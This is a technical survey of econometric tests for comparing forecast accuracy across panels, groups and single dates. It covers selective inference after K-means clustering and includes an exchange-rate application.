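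The p-value can only be a multiple of $2/2^K$. With five blocks, the possible values are 0, 6.25%, 12.5% and so on, so the test rejects at the 5% level only if the p-value is zero. This happens whenever all five averages have the same sign, however small they are. If the null is true, the probability of this is 2/32. The nominal 5% test therefore has an actual size of 6.25%. With fewer blocks, the strict version rejects far too often, while a version that counts ties cannot reject at all:

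| Blocks | Size of nominal 5% test, strict | Size if ties count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The original test of Canay and colleagues breaks ties at the threshold with a random draw, which makes the size exactly 5%. Qu and colleagues leave out the draw and state that the size of their version is within $(3/2)\times2^{-K}$ of the nominal level, but the terms in their proof add up to $3\times2^{-K}$. The smaller bound fails for three blocks, where it allows an error of 18.75 percentage points but the true error is 20. The t-test is the better choice with five blocks or fewer, while the coarseness hardly matters with ten.

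### Gains and losses that cancel

Akgun and colleagues argue that the t-test is unsuitable for the group null because its numerator is the average of the group averages. If forecast 2 is better in one group and forecast 1 is better by the same amount in another group of equal size, the numerator has an expected value of zero even though the group null is false. More data does not help, because the numerator stays small relative to the gap between the two groups, and that gap makes the denominator large.

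Their simulations confirm this for two groups. One forecast had a mean squared error 20% lower than its rival's in half the units and 20% higher in the other half. As the panel grew, C3 detected the difference more often, while S3's rejection rate stayed near 5% and the t-test's fell towards zero.

The t-test also had low power when one forecast was worse for every unit. The reason is that there were only two groups. With two averages,

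$$t=\frac{x_1+x_2}{|x_1-x_2|},$$

and the 5% threshold is 12.7. The test can therefore reject only if both averages have the same sign and the smaller is at least 85% of the larger. This part of the result says little about the t-test with five or ten groups.

The objection also applies without exact cancellation. In a long panel, each $x_j$ is dominated by its expected value, and $t$ approaches $\sqrt K$ times the mean of these expected values divided by their standard deviation. If forecast 2 is better in only one of $K$ groups and the forecasts are equally accurate in the rest, this limit is exactly 1 for any $K$. The t-test then fails to reject even if the advantage is very large. This is a drawback in one of the cases that motivated Qu and colleagues, where a central bank forecasts better than the private sector only during financial crises.

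If the t-test rejects, the group null is still probably false, and one forecast is probably better across most of the groups. But a failure to reject does not show that the forecasts are equally accurate within each group.

The objection also does not apply if the analyst uses time blocks to test the overall null. Qu and colleagues point out that in the factor model of Akgun and colleagues, the expected loss differential averaged over units is the same at every date. All time blocks then have the same expected value, so positive and negative expected values cannot cancel across blocks. Used this way, the time-block t-test is an alternative to S3 that does not require estimating the long-run variance.

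An analyst may instead want to know whether relative accuracy changed between two periods. Viselli (2024), in *Forecast evaluation in panel data*, stresses that this is not what the test for time blocks examines. If forecast 2 has the same advantage in every period, the periods do not differ, but the null of equal accuracy within each period is false. For a comparison of two periods, Ibragimov and Müller developed a two-sample test, which *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) describes. The analyst splits the periods into $q_1$ and $q_2$ blocks and calculates

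$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/q_1+s_2^2/q_2}},$$

with critical values from a t distribution with $\min(q_1,q_2)-1$ degrees of freedom. If the first three blocks in the example come before a crisis and the last two after it, the period means are 0.33 and 0.10 and $t$ is 1.00. The threshold is 12.7, because the later period has only two blocks.

### False rejections by C3

Qu and colleagues, in turn, object that C3 rejects far too often when forecast errors are correlated over time. Their simulations used independent units and a modest autoregressive coefficient of 0.5. With 50 dates, C3 rejected a true null 26–31% of the time for five groups and 55–57% for ten. Even with 1,000 dates, the rates were 8–12%.

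The next table compares the tests in several of their designs, with 50 dates and either five groups or five time blocks. Only the last design, the factor design of Akgun and colleagues, has no correlation over time. (The decorrelated test is the subject of the next part.)

| Design | Time-block t-test | Group t-test | Decorrelated group t-test | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units, coefficient 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 26–31% |
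| Independent units, coefficient 0.8 | 6–7% | 4–6% | 5–6% | 71–72% |
| Group factors | 5% | 5–6% | 5–6% | 23–25% |
| Group and global factors | 4–5% | 14–16% | 5–6% | 23–24% |
| Two factors affecting all units | 4–7% | 54–79% | 5–6% | 12–14% |

The group t-test handles persistence well. Each $x_j$ is an average over the whole record, so persistence raises its variance, and the spread between groups automatically reflects this. By contrast, C3 and S3 must estimate the effect of persistence from a short record.

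C3 also rejected too often in the two designs without persistence, 10–14% of the time with five groups and 26–30% with ten. A covariance matrix for ten groups has 55 different entries, and 50 dates are too few to estimate it well. Even if the date averages are normal and uncorrelated over time, and the analyst leaves out all autocovariances, the exact false rejection rate with ten groups is 19%.

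The simulations of Akgun and colleagues did not reveal the problem because they used two groups and no correlation over time. C3 is reliable for one-step forecasts with a few groups and about 100 dates. With the 20 or 30 annual dates typical of country forecasts, a significant C3 statistic for five or more groups is weak evidence.

### Removing the correlation between groups

The last two rows of the table show that the group t-test has its own weakness. It requires independent groups, but a global recession affects all of them. The group averages then move up or down together. This makes their mean more variable and the spread between them smaller, so a common shock looks like consistent evidence for one forecast.

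If all averages have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the t-statistic is too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{1-\rho}} .$$

For five groups and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 2.4, and the nominal 5% test rejects a true null 32% of the time. In the design with two factors affecting all units, the correlation between groups of 20 units is roughly 0.95. For five such groups, the formula predicts a false rejection rate of 79%, and the simulated rates were 79–81%. Across all panel sizes in that design, the rates ranged from 53% to 83%, and longer records did not reduce them.

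Qu and colleagues therefore transform the group averages before applying the t-test. Let $A_t$ be the vector of the $K$ group averages at date $t$. They estimate how the groups move together and remove this pattern:

$$\hat\Omega_A=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_tA_t',\qquad B=\hat\Omega_A^{-1/2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t .$$

The elements of $B$ then replace $x_1,\dots,x_K$ in the t-test or the randomization test. In the design with two factors, this lowered the false rejection rate of the t-test to 3–7%.

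$\hat\Omega_A$ measures only the correlation between groups at the same date. That is enough if the common and group-specific shocks are equally persistent, as they were in the simulations. If the common shock lasts longer than the group-specific ones, as in a long recession, the groups remain correlated over longer periods and the test may still reject too often.

The transformation can change the conclusion considerably. With equal variances and correlations, it divides the t-statistic by the factor above. If the five averages in the earlier example came from groups of equal size with a correlation of 0.5, the t-statistic would fall from 2.23 to 0.91. Most of this fall corrects an overstatement of the evidence, since in this symmetric case the transformed statistic compares the overall mean with the correct standard error, as S3 does. The test loses power relative to S3 because its threshold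 is higher, at 2.78 for five groups compared with 1.96.

If the groups are independent, estimating $\hat\Omega_A$ only adds noise. Qu and colleagues do not subtract the means from $A_t$, so part of any real difference in accuracy is counted as correlation between the groups. In their simulations, decorrelation could reduce power, and the time-block tests were slightly more powerful than the group tests even without decorrelation.

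Decorrelation does not resolve the objection of Akgun and colleagues either, because the test still averages the transformed values over groups. Gains and losses that cancelled before may no longer cancel, but other combinations will, and these are harder to interpret because they depend on the estimated correlations.

### A Wald test with F critical values

A better threshold for the Wald test would keep its ability to detect offsetting differences without so many false rejections. Akgün and colleagues provide one in the November 2026 version of their paper on unknown groups, which also covers groups chosen in advance. They estimate the covariance matrix from $B$ slow cosine waves, as in the fixed-smoothing test of the overall null, and account for the noise in this estimate. The statistic is

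$$W=\frac{B-G+1}{G\,B}\;T\,\bar{\mathbf d}'\,\hat\Omega_B^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf d},$$

and under the group null it approximately follows an F distribution with $G$ and $B-G+1$ degrees of freedom. The number of waves has to be at least as large as the number of groups.

The correction matters more as the number of groups grows. The next table gives the 5% critical values of $T\,\bar{\mathbf d}'\hat\Omega_B^{-1}\bar{\mathbf d}$ for 14 waves, a plausible number for about 50 dates.

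| Groups | Chi-squared threshold | Threshold implied by the F distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 132.6 |

With ten groups, the test can detect only very large differences, because fifty dates are too few to estimate the groups' covariances reliably. The F distribution accounts for this, unlike the chi-squared threshold. An analyst with a short record should therefore merge groups before looking at the results.

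Akgün and colleagues simulated the test on panels with 80 units in three groups, common factors and 20 to 200 dates. At a nominal 5% level, it rejected a true null in 4.6% to 6.1% of samples. They then gave the groups expected loss differentials of −0.30, −0.20 and +0.25, which cancel over the whole panel, so the overall null was true. With 50 dates, the test rejected the group null in 95.8% of samples.

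These results answer much, but not all, of Qu and colleagues' criticism. The noise that Akgün and colleagues added to the forecasts had an autoregressive coefficient of only 0.2, and there were never more than three true groups. The simulations do not show how well the test works with the coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8 at which C3 performed so poorly.

The same framework can test for differences in particular periods. The analyst multiplies the loss differentials by an indicator that equals 1 in crisis years and 0 otherwise, and adds the resulting averages to the vector of means. Unlike the t-test on time blocks, this test can detect an advantage that exists only during crises. But each indicator adds one restriction per group, which raises the threshold just as adding groups would, and the record must include enough crisis years for their average to be approximately normal.

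## Tests when the groups are found in the data

The Wald test with F critical values can detect gains and losses that cancel across groups, but the analyst has to specify the groups first, and they are often unknown. For instance, the quality of IMF forecasts varies with a country's political alignment with major donors, which standard country classifications do not capture. Akgün and colleagues, who give this example, argue that the relevant groups are those that differ in relative accuracy. The analyst then has to estimate the groups from the loss differentials, and the test must account for this estimation.

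### How sorting creates a difference

Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate for each of 80 countries and the loss differentials are independent noise. Each country's average loss differential over time still differs from zero by chance, with standard error $s$. An analyst puts the 40 countries with the highest averages in one group and the other 40 in another. If the averages are normally distributed, the group means are about $+0.8s$ and $-0.8s$.

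A test that treats these groups as given uses a standard error of $s/\sqrt{40} = 0.16s$ for each mean, so both means appear to lie five standard errors from zero. The Wald statistic is about 51, far above the chi-squared threshold of 5.99 for two groups. A longer record does not help, because it shrinks the group means and their standard errors in the same proportion. Adding countries makes the problem worse, because the statistic is about $0.64n$.

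Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the subject, defines it as using the same data both to select a question and to answer it. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, also show that splitting the sample does not solve the problem. Suppose we form groups from half the observations, assign each remaining observation to the nearest group, and test only the remaining half. The assignment still uses the values of those observations, so it separates them just as the original sorting did.

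### Grouping the units with K-means

Akgün and colleagues form the groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For a given number of groups $G$, it looks for the grouping that minimises the squared distance between each loss differential and the mean of its group. For a unit with average $\bar d_i$ and a group with mean $m$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_{it}-m)^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_{it}-\bar d_i)^2 + T(\bar d_i-m)^2 .$$

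The first term on the right is the same whichever group the unit joins, so the algorithm only needs the $n$ unit averages.

The algorithm starts by drawing $G$ units at random and using their averages as the initial group means. It then assigns every unit to the nearest mean, recalculates the means, and repeats these two steps until no unit changes group. The result can depend on the starting units, so the analyst runs the algorithm from many random starts and keeps the grouping with the smallest total squared distance.

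### Comparing only data that give the same groups

For two of the resulting groups, $g$ and $h$, the scaled distance between their means is

$$D = \sqrt T\,\frac{|\bar d_g-\bar d_h|}{\hat\omega_{gh}},$$

where $\hat\omega_{gh}^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the difference between the two groups' date averages. If the analyst had chosen the groups beforehand and their expected differentials were equal, $D$ would behave like the absolute value of a standard normal variable $Z$, with a 5% threshold of 1.96. K-means tends to produce groups with a large $D$, so that threshold is too low.

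Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the observed difference only with differences in data sets that would have led to the same groups. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) defines the p-value as the proportion of these data sets that would show a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal.

To calculate it, the analyst moves the two groups closer together or further apart and reruns K-means each time, with the same starting units. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of distances at which the algorithm returns the original groups. The p-value is

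$$p = \Pr\left(|Z|\ge D \;\middle|\; |Z|\in\mathcal S\right),$$

which comes from a normal distribution truncated to $\mathcal S$. The analyst can find $\mathcal S$ exactly, without trying every distance. The unit averages move in straight lines, so each comparison that K-means makes is a quadratic function of the distance, and the grouping can change only where one of these functions crosses zero.

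An invented example shows how much the correction matters. Four independent countries have average loss differentials of −1.6, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.6, measured in standard errors. The best split into two groups separates the negative values from the positive ones, giving group means of −1.1 and 1.1. The difference between the means of two pairs has a standard error of 1, so $D = 2.2$. The usual p-value is 0.028, which looks significant.

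Now push the groups together, keeping the gap of 1.0 within each pair. At a distance of 1.3, the four averages are −1.15, −0.15, 0.15 and 1.15. The best grouping now puts one of the outer countries on its own and the other three together. The original groups survive only at distances above 1.37, so

$$p = \frac{\Pr(|Z|\ge 2.2)}{\Pr(|Z|\ge 1.37)} = \frac{0.028}{0.172} = 0.16 .$$

A distance of 2.2 is not surprising among data sets that would have produced these groups. The strength of the evidence depends on how far $D$ lies above the lower edge of $\mathcal S$. If the clustering had still produced these groups at distances down to 0.5, the p-value would have been 0.045.

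### Allowing for shared shocks

In the example, both countries in a pair move by the same amount. This is correct if the countries are independent and equally noisy, because the gaps within each pair then contain no information about the distance between the pairs.

Common shocks can violate this assumption. Suppose Chile and Poland belong to the same group, and a recession favours forecast 2 in both countries but affects Chile twice as strongly. In samples where the recession has raised the group's mean, Chile's average will also tend to be high relative to Poland's. Shifting both countries' data by the same amount therefore gives the wrong set of data for comparison.

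Chen and Witten assume independent observations. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023) extends their approach to dependent ones, but Akgün and colleagues note that it requires every pair of observations to be equally related. Country forecasts rarely meet that condition.

Akgün and colleagues instead move each unit by its own amount. Let $g$ be the group with the higher mean, and let $\hat c_i$ be the estimated long-run covariance between unit $i$'s loss differentials and the difference between the two groups' averages. At distance $x$, the unit's average becomes

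$$\bar d_i(x) = \bar d_i + \frac{x-D}{\sqrt T}\,\frac{\hat c_i}{\hat\omega_{gh}} .$$

A country that reacts strongly to the common shock moves further than the others, and a country outside both groups can also move. In long panels, what remains of the data is then independent of the distance, however the units depend on each other, as long as no unit's series is an exact combination of the others.

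However, the panel may be too short to estimate $\hat c_i$ well for every unit. Akgün and colleagues therefore also try a shrinkage estimator, which pulls each $\hat c_i$ towards the value implied by equal movements, more strongly when the estimates are noisy.

Their simulations suggest that unequal movements matter less than the theory implies. In a design where units reacted very differently to a common factor, tests with equal movements rejected a true null 5–8% of the time with 50 or more dates. They also had much more power than tests with estimated movements. But all these tests used a value of $\hat\omega_{gh}$ that allows for dependence, so the result does not justify ignoring dependence altogether.

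### From pairs of groups to the group null

The group null holds if all groups have the same expected differential and the overall mean is zero. Akgün and colleagues therefore merge the p-values for all $G(G-1)/2$ pairs with the p-value of the fixed-smoothing test of the overall null. With $m$ p-values in total, the merged p-value is

$$p_{\text{merged}} = \frac{20}{19}\,m\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j^{-20}\right)^{-1/20},$$

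or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is usually close to $m$ times the smallest p-value, plus 5%. For example, three groups with pairwise p-values of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.45 and an overall p-value of 0.01 give a merged p-value of 0.042. The formula is valid however the p-values depend on each other. When gains and losses cancel across groups, however, the overall p-value adds no evidence and still increases $m$. An alternative is a direct selective test that all the group means are zero, which needs no merging.

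The analyst also has to choose the number of groups. Let $V(G)$ be the average squared distance between the loss differentials and their group means. The chosen number, from two up to some maximum, minimises

$$IC(G) = \ln V(G) + 1.5\,(G+n)\,\frac{\ln(nT)}{nT} .$$

With 80 units and 200 dates, another group has to reduce $V(G)$ by only about 0.09%. This rule is less lenient than it sounds, because most of $V(G)$ is variation over time within each unit, which no grouping can remove.

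Choosing $G$ in this way uses the data again, so $\mathcal S$ includes only distances at which the criterion would have chosen the same number of groups. In simulations with three true groups, the criterion chose three in up to 84% of panels, but in only 8% when the groups were far apart and the record was long. It usually chose too many in that case, which can reduce power but does not invalidate the test.

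If the test rejects, the analyst can look for the groups responsible by testing each group mean against zero, again with a truncated distribution. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. With three groups, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any adjusted p-value that is below the one before it to match. These tests often have little power because $\mathcal S$ is narrow. Moving one group towards zero soon brings it close to its neighbours, where K-means would form different groups.

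### Size and power with 80 units

Akgün and colleagues ran these tests on the same simulated panels as their test with known groups. They simulated 1,000 panels for each setting, each with 80 units in groups of 20, 20 and 40. One forecaster used a first-order autoregression with an intercept, the other used one without, and added noise controlled their relative accuracy. The naive test, which treats the groups from K-means as if the analyst had chosen them in advance, rejected a true null in 98.2% of panels with 20 dates and in at least 99.9% with 50 or more. The merged selective test rejected it in 4.1–5.9% of panels, and the direct selective test in 5.8–8.5%.

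In another experiment, there were only two true groups, but K-means had to form three. With 200 dates and a large difference between the true groups, it split one of them in 27% of panels. Comparing the two parts then gave a false positive every time with the naive test and 4.7% of the time with the selective test.

The next table shows how often the tests detected real differences. In the first four rows, the differences cancel out across the whole panel. The next part covers the sample-split test.

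| Expected differentials of the three groups | Dates | Groups known | Sample split | Merged selective | Merged, with shrinkage | Direct selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30, −0.20, 0.25 | 50 | 96% | 12% | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| −0.30, −0.20, 0.25 | 200 | 100% | 89% | 18% | 38% | 28% |
| −0.60, −0.40, 0.50 | 50 | 100% | 68% | 11% | 35% | 23% |
| −0.60, −0.40, 0.50 | 200 | 100% | 100% | 48% | 92% | 51% |
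| −0.18, −0.08, 0.38 | 50 | 96% | 17% | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| −0.18, −0.08, 0.38 | 200 | 100% | 93% | 51% | 62% | 29% |
| −0.35, −0.15, 0.75 | 50 | 100% | 70% | 40% | 56% | 21% |
| −0.35, −0.15, 0.75 | 200 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 51% |

The tests have much less power when the groups are unknown. When gains and losses cancel, the merged test without shrinkage misses even the larger differences in about half the panels with 200 dates. One reason is that K-means recovers the true groups poorly from noisy averages. The selective test also discards most of the evidence in the separation between groups, because K-means used that separation to form them.

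Shrinkage recovers much of this power, with a false rejection rate only slightly above 5% (6.5% with 50 dates and 5.9% with 200). To simplify the computation, Chen and Witten compare only data sets that give the same groups at every step of the algorithm. With the same restriction, the merged test's rejection rate in the fourth row falls from 48% to 3%. Adding some randomness to the clustering may increase power. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) reports that this worked for another clustering method, and Akgün and colleagues suggest it for future research.

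The selective test can reject even when the units do not fall into distinct types. If relative accuracy varies smoothly from country to country, K-means still cuts the range into groups with different expected differentials, and the test will sometimes detect the difference. When there are no distinct groups, tests of the joint null on individual units are much more powerful.

### Splitting the record

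A simpler solution is to find the groups in the early dates and test them on the later ones. Unlike splitting the observations, this works because every unit has data in both parts and the later data are not used to form the groups. Patton and Weller (2023), in *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity via k-means Clustering*, used this approach to test whether a panel contains one cluster or several. Akgün and colleagues adapted it to the group null and to strong dependence between units. In most of their simulations, they used the first 20% of dates to find the groups. They then left a short gap to weaken the dependence between the two parts and applied the Wald test with F critical values to the remaining dates.

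Its false rejection rate was 4.0–6.7%, and it had much more power than the selective tests in most of the table's settings. With expected differentials of −0.30, −0.20 and 0.25 and 200 dates, it detected the difference in 89% of panels, compared with 18% for the merged test and 38% with shrinkage. Even a grouping based on 40 dates was close enough to the true one, and the remaining dates provided independent evidence.

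This advantage depends on stable relative accuracy. In another simulation, each group's expected differential changed sign halfway through, so its average over the whole record was zero. When the groups were formed using the first half of the dates, the sample-split test rejected the null in 95% of panels with 200 dates, compared with 3% for the merged selective test. The sample-split test detected a real difference in the second half, but that result is weak evidence about average accuracy over the full record. When only 20% of the dates were used for grouping, the sample-split test rejected about 7% of the time, because the break fell within the test period and inflated the estimated variance.

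Selective tests group units by their time averages, so they can also miss differences between groups when individual units change groups. Custodio João (2024), in *Testing for Clustering Under Switching*, shows that K-means on time averages then converges to groups with identical means, and modifies Patton and Weller's test to allow for switching.

Sample splitting is the better choice for a long record with no sign of a break. The selective test with shrinkage is safer if relative accuracy may have changed and the analyst wants to know about the whole period.

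### An application to exchange rates

Akgün and colleagues compared 13 methods of forecasting exchange rates one month ahead against a first-order autoregression, AR(1), which predicts each currency's return from its return the month before. The data cover 86 currencies against the US dollar, with 238 monthly forecasts from March 2004 to December 2023. Each forecast used the previous 60 months of data.

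They measured returns and losses relative to each currency's variability in those 60 months. They also capped returns at five standard deviations, since a single devaluation could otherwise put a currency in a group of its own. They removed 36 currencies that moved almost exactly with another, such as those pegged to the euro, because the test does not allow identical series.

The table gives the mean loss differential, with the competing method as forecast 1 and AR(1) as forecast 2, so positive values favour AR(1). The last two columns use shrinkage.

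| Method | Mean differential | p-value, overall null | p-value, group null (merged) | p-value, equal group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with up to six lags | 0.076 | <0.005 | <0.005 | 1.00 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 0.036 | <0.005 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| No change in the exchange rate | 0.298 | <0.005 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| AR(1), coefficient shrunk towards zero | −0.011 | <0.005 | <0.005 | 1.00 |
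| AR(1), one coefficient for all currencies | 0.004 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| AR(1), coefficients shrunk towards the common one | −0.024 | <0.005 | <0.005 | 0.57 |
| AR(1), three groups of coefficients | −0.010 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.146 | <0.005 | <0.005 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.769 | <0.005 | <0.005 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
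| Ridge regression on common factors | 0.017 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One boosting model for all currencies | 0.020 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of five methods | 0.012 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The naive test rejected the group null for all 13 methods. Judging by the selective tests, most of these rejections reflect a difference in overall accuracy. XGBoost and the support vector machine, for example, were clearly less accurate than AR(1), but there is little evidence that their disadvantage varied between groups. After a correction for testing 13 methods, only the no-change forecast still shows different group means.

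The no-change forecast is the random walk of earlier sections. AR(1) was much more accurate on average, but K-means found five very different groups:

| Currencies | Number | Mean differential |
|---|---|---|
| Most floating currencies, including the euro, yen and pound | 68 | −0.036 |
| A mixed group | 12 | 0.24 |
| Ghana, Honduras, Sierra Leone | 3 | 1.0 |
| Costa Rica, Rwanda | 2 | 2.2 |
| Nicaragua | 1 | 17.9 |

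For 68 of the 86 currencies, the no-change forecast was slightly more accurate than AR(1). Nicaragua alone contributes about 0.21 to the overall mean of 0.298. Its currency lost value at a nearly constant rate. AR(1) captured this trend through the average return of the past 60 months, but the no-change forecast missed it every month. Dividing by the currency's low variability then made the no-change forecast's loss very large.

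This result is fairly robust but depends partly on the version of the test. Without shrinkage, the p-value for equal group means is 0.66 with the chosen five groups, but a direct test without shrinkage rejects equal means if the analyst fixes the number of groups at two or three.

For the AR(1) with one coefficient for all currencies, gains for some currencies may cancel losses for others. It was slightly more accurate than the benchmark for 79 currencies, with a mean differential of −0.029, but less accurate for six others (0.285) and for Nicaragua (0.885). The p-value is 0.69 in the overall test and 0.02 in the direct selective test. However, the evidence is weak because the direct test rejects only with three groups, its p-value rises to 0.10 with 10 random starts instead of 100, and its result is not significant after correction for testing 13 methods.

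## Comparing forecasts on a single date

The tests of the overall null measure uncertainty by how much the average loss differential varies from date to date, so they need several dates. Sometimes only one is available, for instance because a forecaster has just started publishing, or the question is about a single date, such as whether the IMF or private forecasters did better in 2009. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing forecasting performance in cross-sections*, work out when having many units can make up for having only one date. This depends mainly on whether shocks shared by the units affect both forecasts equally.

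### How a common shock can cancel

Suppose that one common shock $f_t$ reaches every unit. The error of forecast $m$ for unit $i$ is a loading times this shock, plus a unit-specific part:

$$e_{m,it} = \lambda_{m,i}\,f_t + u_{m,it}, \qquad m = 1, 2.$$

The unit-specific parts have a mean of zero and are independent across units. Squaring both errors and subtracting gives the loss differential:

$$d_{it} = (\lambda_{1,i}^2 - \lambda_{2,i}^2)\,f_t^2 + 2f_t\,(\lambda_{1,i}u_{1,it} - \lambda_{2,i}u_{2,it}) + u_{1,it}^2 - u_{2,it}^2 .$$

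If neither forecaster saw any of the shock coming, both errors contain its full effect on the unit. The two loadings are then equal, and the squared shock cancels:

$$d_{it} = 2\lambda_i f_t\,(u_{1,it} - u_{2,it}) + u_{1,it}^2 - u_{2,it}^2 .$$

For example, suppose a recession lowers growth by 5 points in a country with a loading of 1 for both forecasts, and the forecasts' unit-specific errors are 0.5 and −0.3. The forecast errors are then −4.5 and −5.3, their squares are 20.25 and 28.09, and the loss differential is −7.84. The cross term contributes −8, and the squared unit-specific errors contribute only 0.16.

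In this country, the shock turned a small advantage for forecast 2 into a large one for forecast 1. In another country, forecast 2 may have the luckier unit-specific error, which makes the cross term positive. Over many countries, the cross terms average out.

The shock still adds noise. If all the unit-specific errors are independent and normal with variance 1, the loss differential has a standard deviation of 2 when there is no shock and 14.3 when the shock is −5. With 1,000 units, the standard error of the mean is 0.06 in the calm year and 0.45 in the recession. Small differences in unit-specific accuracy are therefore harder to detect in a crisis, even if the shock affects both forecasts equally.

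### When it does not cancel

Now suppose that forecaster 2 anticipated a fifth of the recession, which lowers the loading of forecast 2 to 0.8 in every country. The first term of the loss differential becomes

$$(1^2 - 0.8^2)\times(-5)^2 = 0.36\times 25 = 9 .$$

With the same unit-specific errors as before, the forecast errors are −4.5 and −4.3, and the differential is 1.76 instead of −7.84. Every country's differential contains the same 9 points, so averaging over more countries cannot remove them. If the unit-specific errors of both forecasts have the same variance, the mean settles near 9 as the number of countries grows.

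Equal loadings are not enough if one forecaster is generally more optimistic. A recession then favours the more pessimistic forecast in every country, as in the earlier example of two forecasts with a constant gap between them.

A single date allows a partial check of whether the shock cancels. If the shock has the same average effect on both forecasts and neither is more optimistic, their mean errors should be about equal. With loadings of 1 and 0.8 and a shock of −5, the mean errors are about −5 and −4, a gap that is obvious with 100 countries. But the squared shock may not cancel even when the mean errors are equal. If forecast 1 has a loading of 1.2 in half the countries and 0.8 in the others, while forecast 2 has a loading of 1 everywhere, the mean errors are about equal, but the average squared loadings are 1.04 and 1. A shock of −5 then still adds 1 point to the mean differential.

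Data from earlier dates, if there are any, give better evidence of whether common shocks cancel. When the squared shock cancels and neither forecaster is generally more optimistic, the loss differentials of different units are uncorrelated. A strong correlation in past data therefore suggests that common shocks do not cancel. Akgun and colleagues found strong dependence between the loss differentials in both of their applications to OECD and IMF forecasts, so an analyst should not assume that common shocks cancel in such forecasts.

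### The test statistics

The single-date test is an ordinary t-test across units. Let $\bar d_t$ be the mean loss differential at the date in question. The statistic is

$$Z_t = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d_t}{\hat\sigma_t}, \qquad \hat\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_{it} - \bar d_t)^2 ,$$

and with many units its 5% threshold is 1.96. The formula is the same as for the t-test on date averages, $\tilde S_3$, but with units in place of dates. The units therefore have to provide the independence that $\tilde S_3$ gets from the dates. Given the common shock, the remaining errors must be independent across units, and no single unit may dominate the average.

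If neighbouring units are correlated, this condition fails even without a common shock, and the single-date test rejects a true null too often, as S1 does.

The test can also reject too rarely. If the loadings differ between units, the shock gives each unit its own expected loss differential, $\mu_{it}$. The variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$ then includes the spread of these expected values as well as the noise. The spread matters only for conclusions about a wider population. For a statement about these particular units, the appropriate statistic is

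$$Z_t^* = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d_t}{\hat\tau_t}, \qquad \hat\tau_t^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_{it} - \hat\mu_{it})^2 ,$$

where $\hat\mu_{it}$ is an estimate of $\mu_{it}$.

Suppose the shock is −5 and the unit-specific errors have variance 1. Forecast 2 has a loading of 0.8 in every unit, while forecast 1 has a loading of 1.0 in half the units and 0.53 in the other half. The expected differential is then +9 in one half and −9 in the other, so the null of equal average accuracy is true for these units. The noise variance averages 132, but $\hat\sigma_t^2$ is about 213, so $Z_t$ rejects the null only 1.3% of the time.

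$Z_t^*$ would reject 5% of the time if the $\mu_{it}$ were known, but one date is not enough to estimate a separate $\mu_{it}$ for each unit. The analyst needs either a longer record or groups of units with similar loadings. Without either, $Z_t$ is the safer choice because it errs towards rejecting too rarely.

### Two different null hypotheses

A single date also forces the analyst to decide what "equally accurate" means when the shock could have been different. The unconditional null averages over all the shocks that might have occurred:

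$$E(\bar d_t) = 0 .$$

The conditional null takes the actual shock as given, along with the loadings:

$$E(\bar d_t \mid f_t, \lambda) = 0 .$$

If the two forecasts have equal loadings and the unit-specific errors average zero, the expected differential is $\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2$ for any value of the shock, where $\sigma_m^2$ is the average variance of the unit-specific errors of forecast $m$. The two nulls are then both true or both false, and $Z_t$ tests both. If the loadings differ, one null can be true while the other is false.

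In an invented example, forecast 1 has a loading of 1 for every unit and a unit-specific variance of 1. Forecast 2 reacts less to the common shock, with a loading of 0.8, but its unit-specific variance is larger, at 2.44. The expected differential for a given shock is

$$E(\bar d_t \mid f_t) = 0.36 f_t^2 - 1.44 .$$

The shock has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so $f_t^2$ averages 4. The unconditional expected differential is $0.36\times 4 - 1.44 = 0$, so the unconditional null is true. The table gives results for particular dates with 1,000 units and normal, independent unit-specific errors.

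| Shock | Expected differential | Standard error | Typical $Z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.44 | 0.12 | −12.2 |
| 2 or −2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| −5 | 7.56 | 0.52 | 14.5 |

In a calm year the test strongly favours forecast 1, and in a deep recession it strongly favours forecast 2. Each result is correct for its own date but is a false rejection of the unconditional null. If the shock is normally distributed, forecast 1 has the lower expected loss on 68% of dates, but forecast 2 makes up for this with much smaller losses in the worst years.

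Rejecting the conditional null shows that one forecast was more accurate on that date by more than chance variation in individual units can explain. It does not show that the same forecast will be more accurate next time, when the shock may be smaller. Predicting that would require knowing how the expected differential changes with the shock and how often shocks of each size occur, but a single date provides evidence about only one shock.

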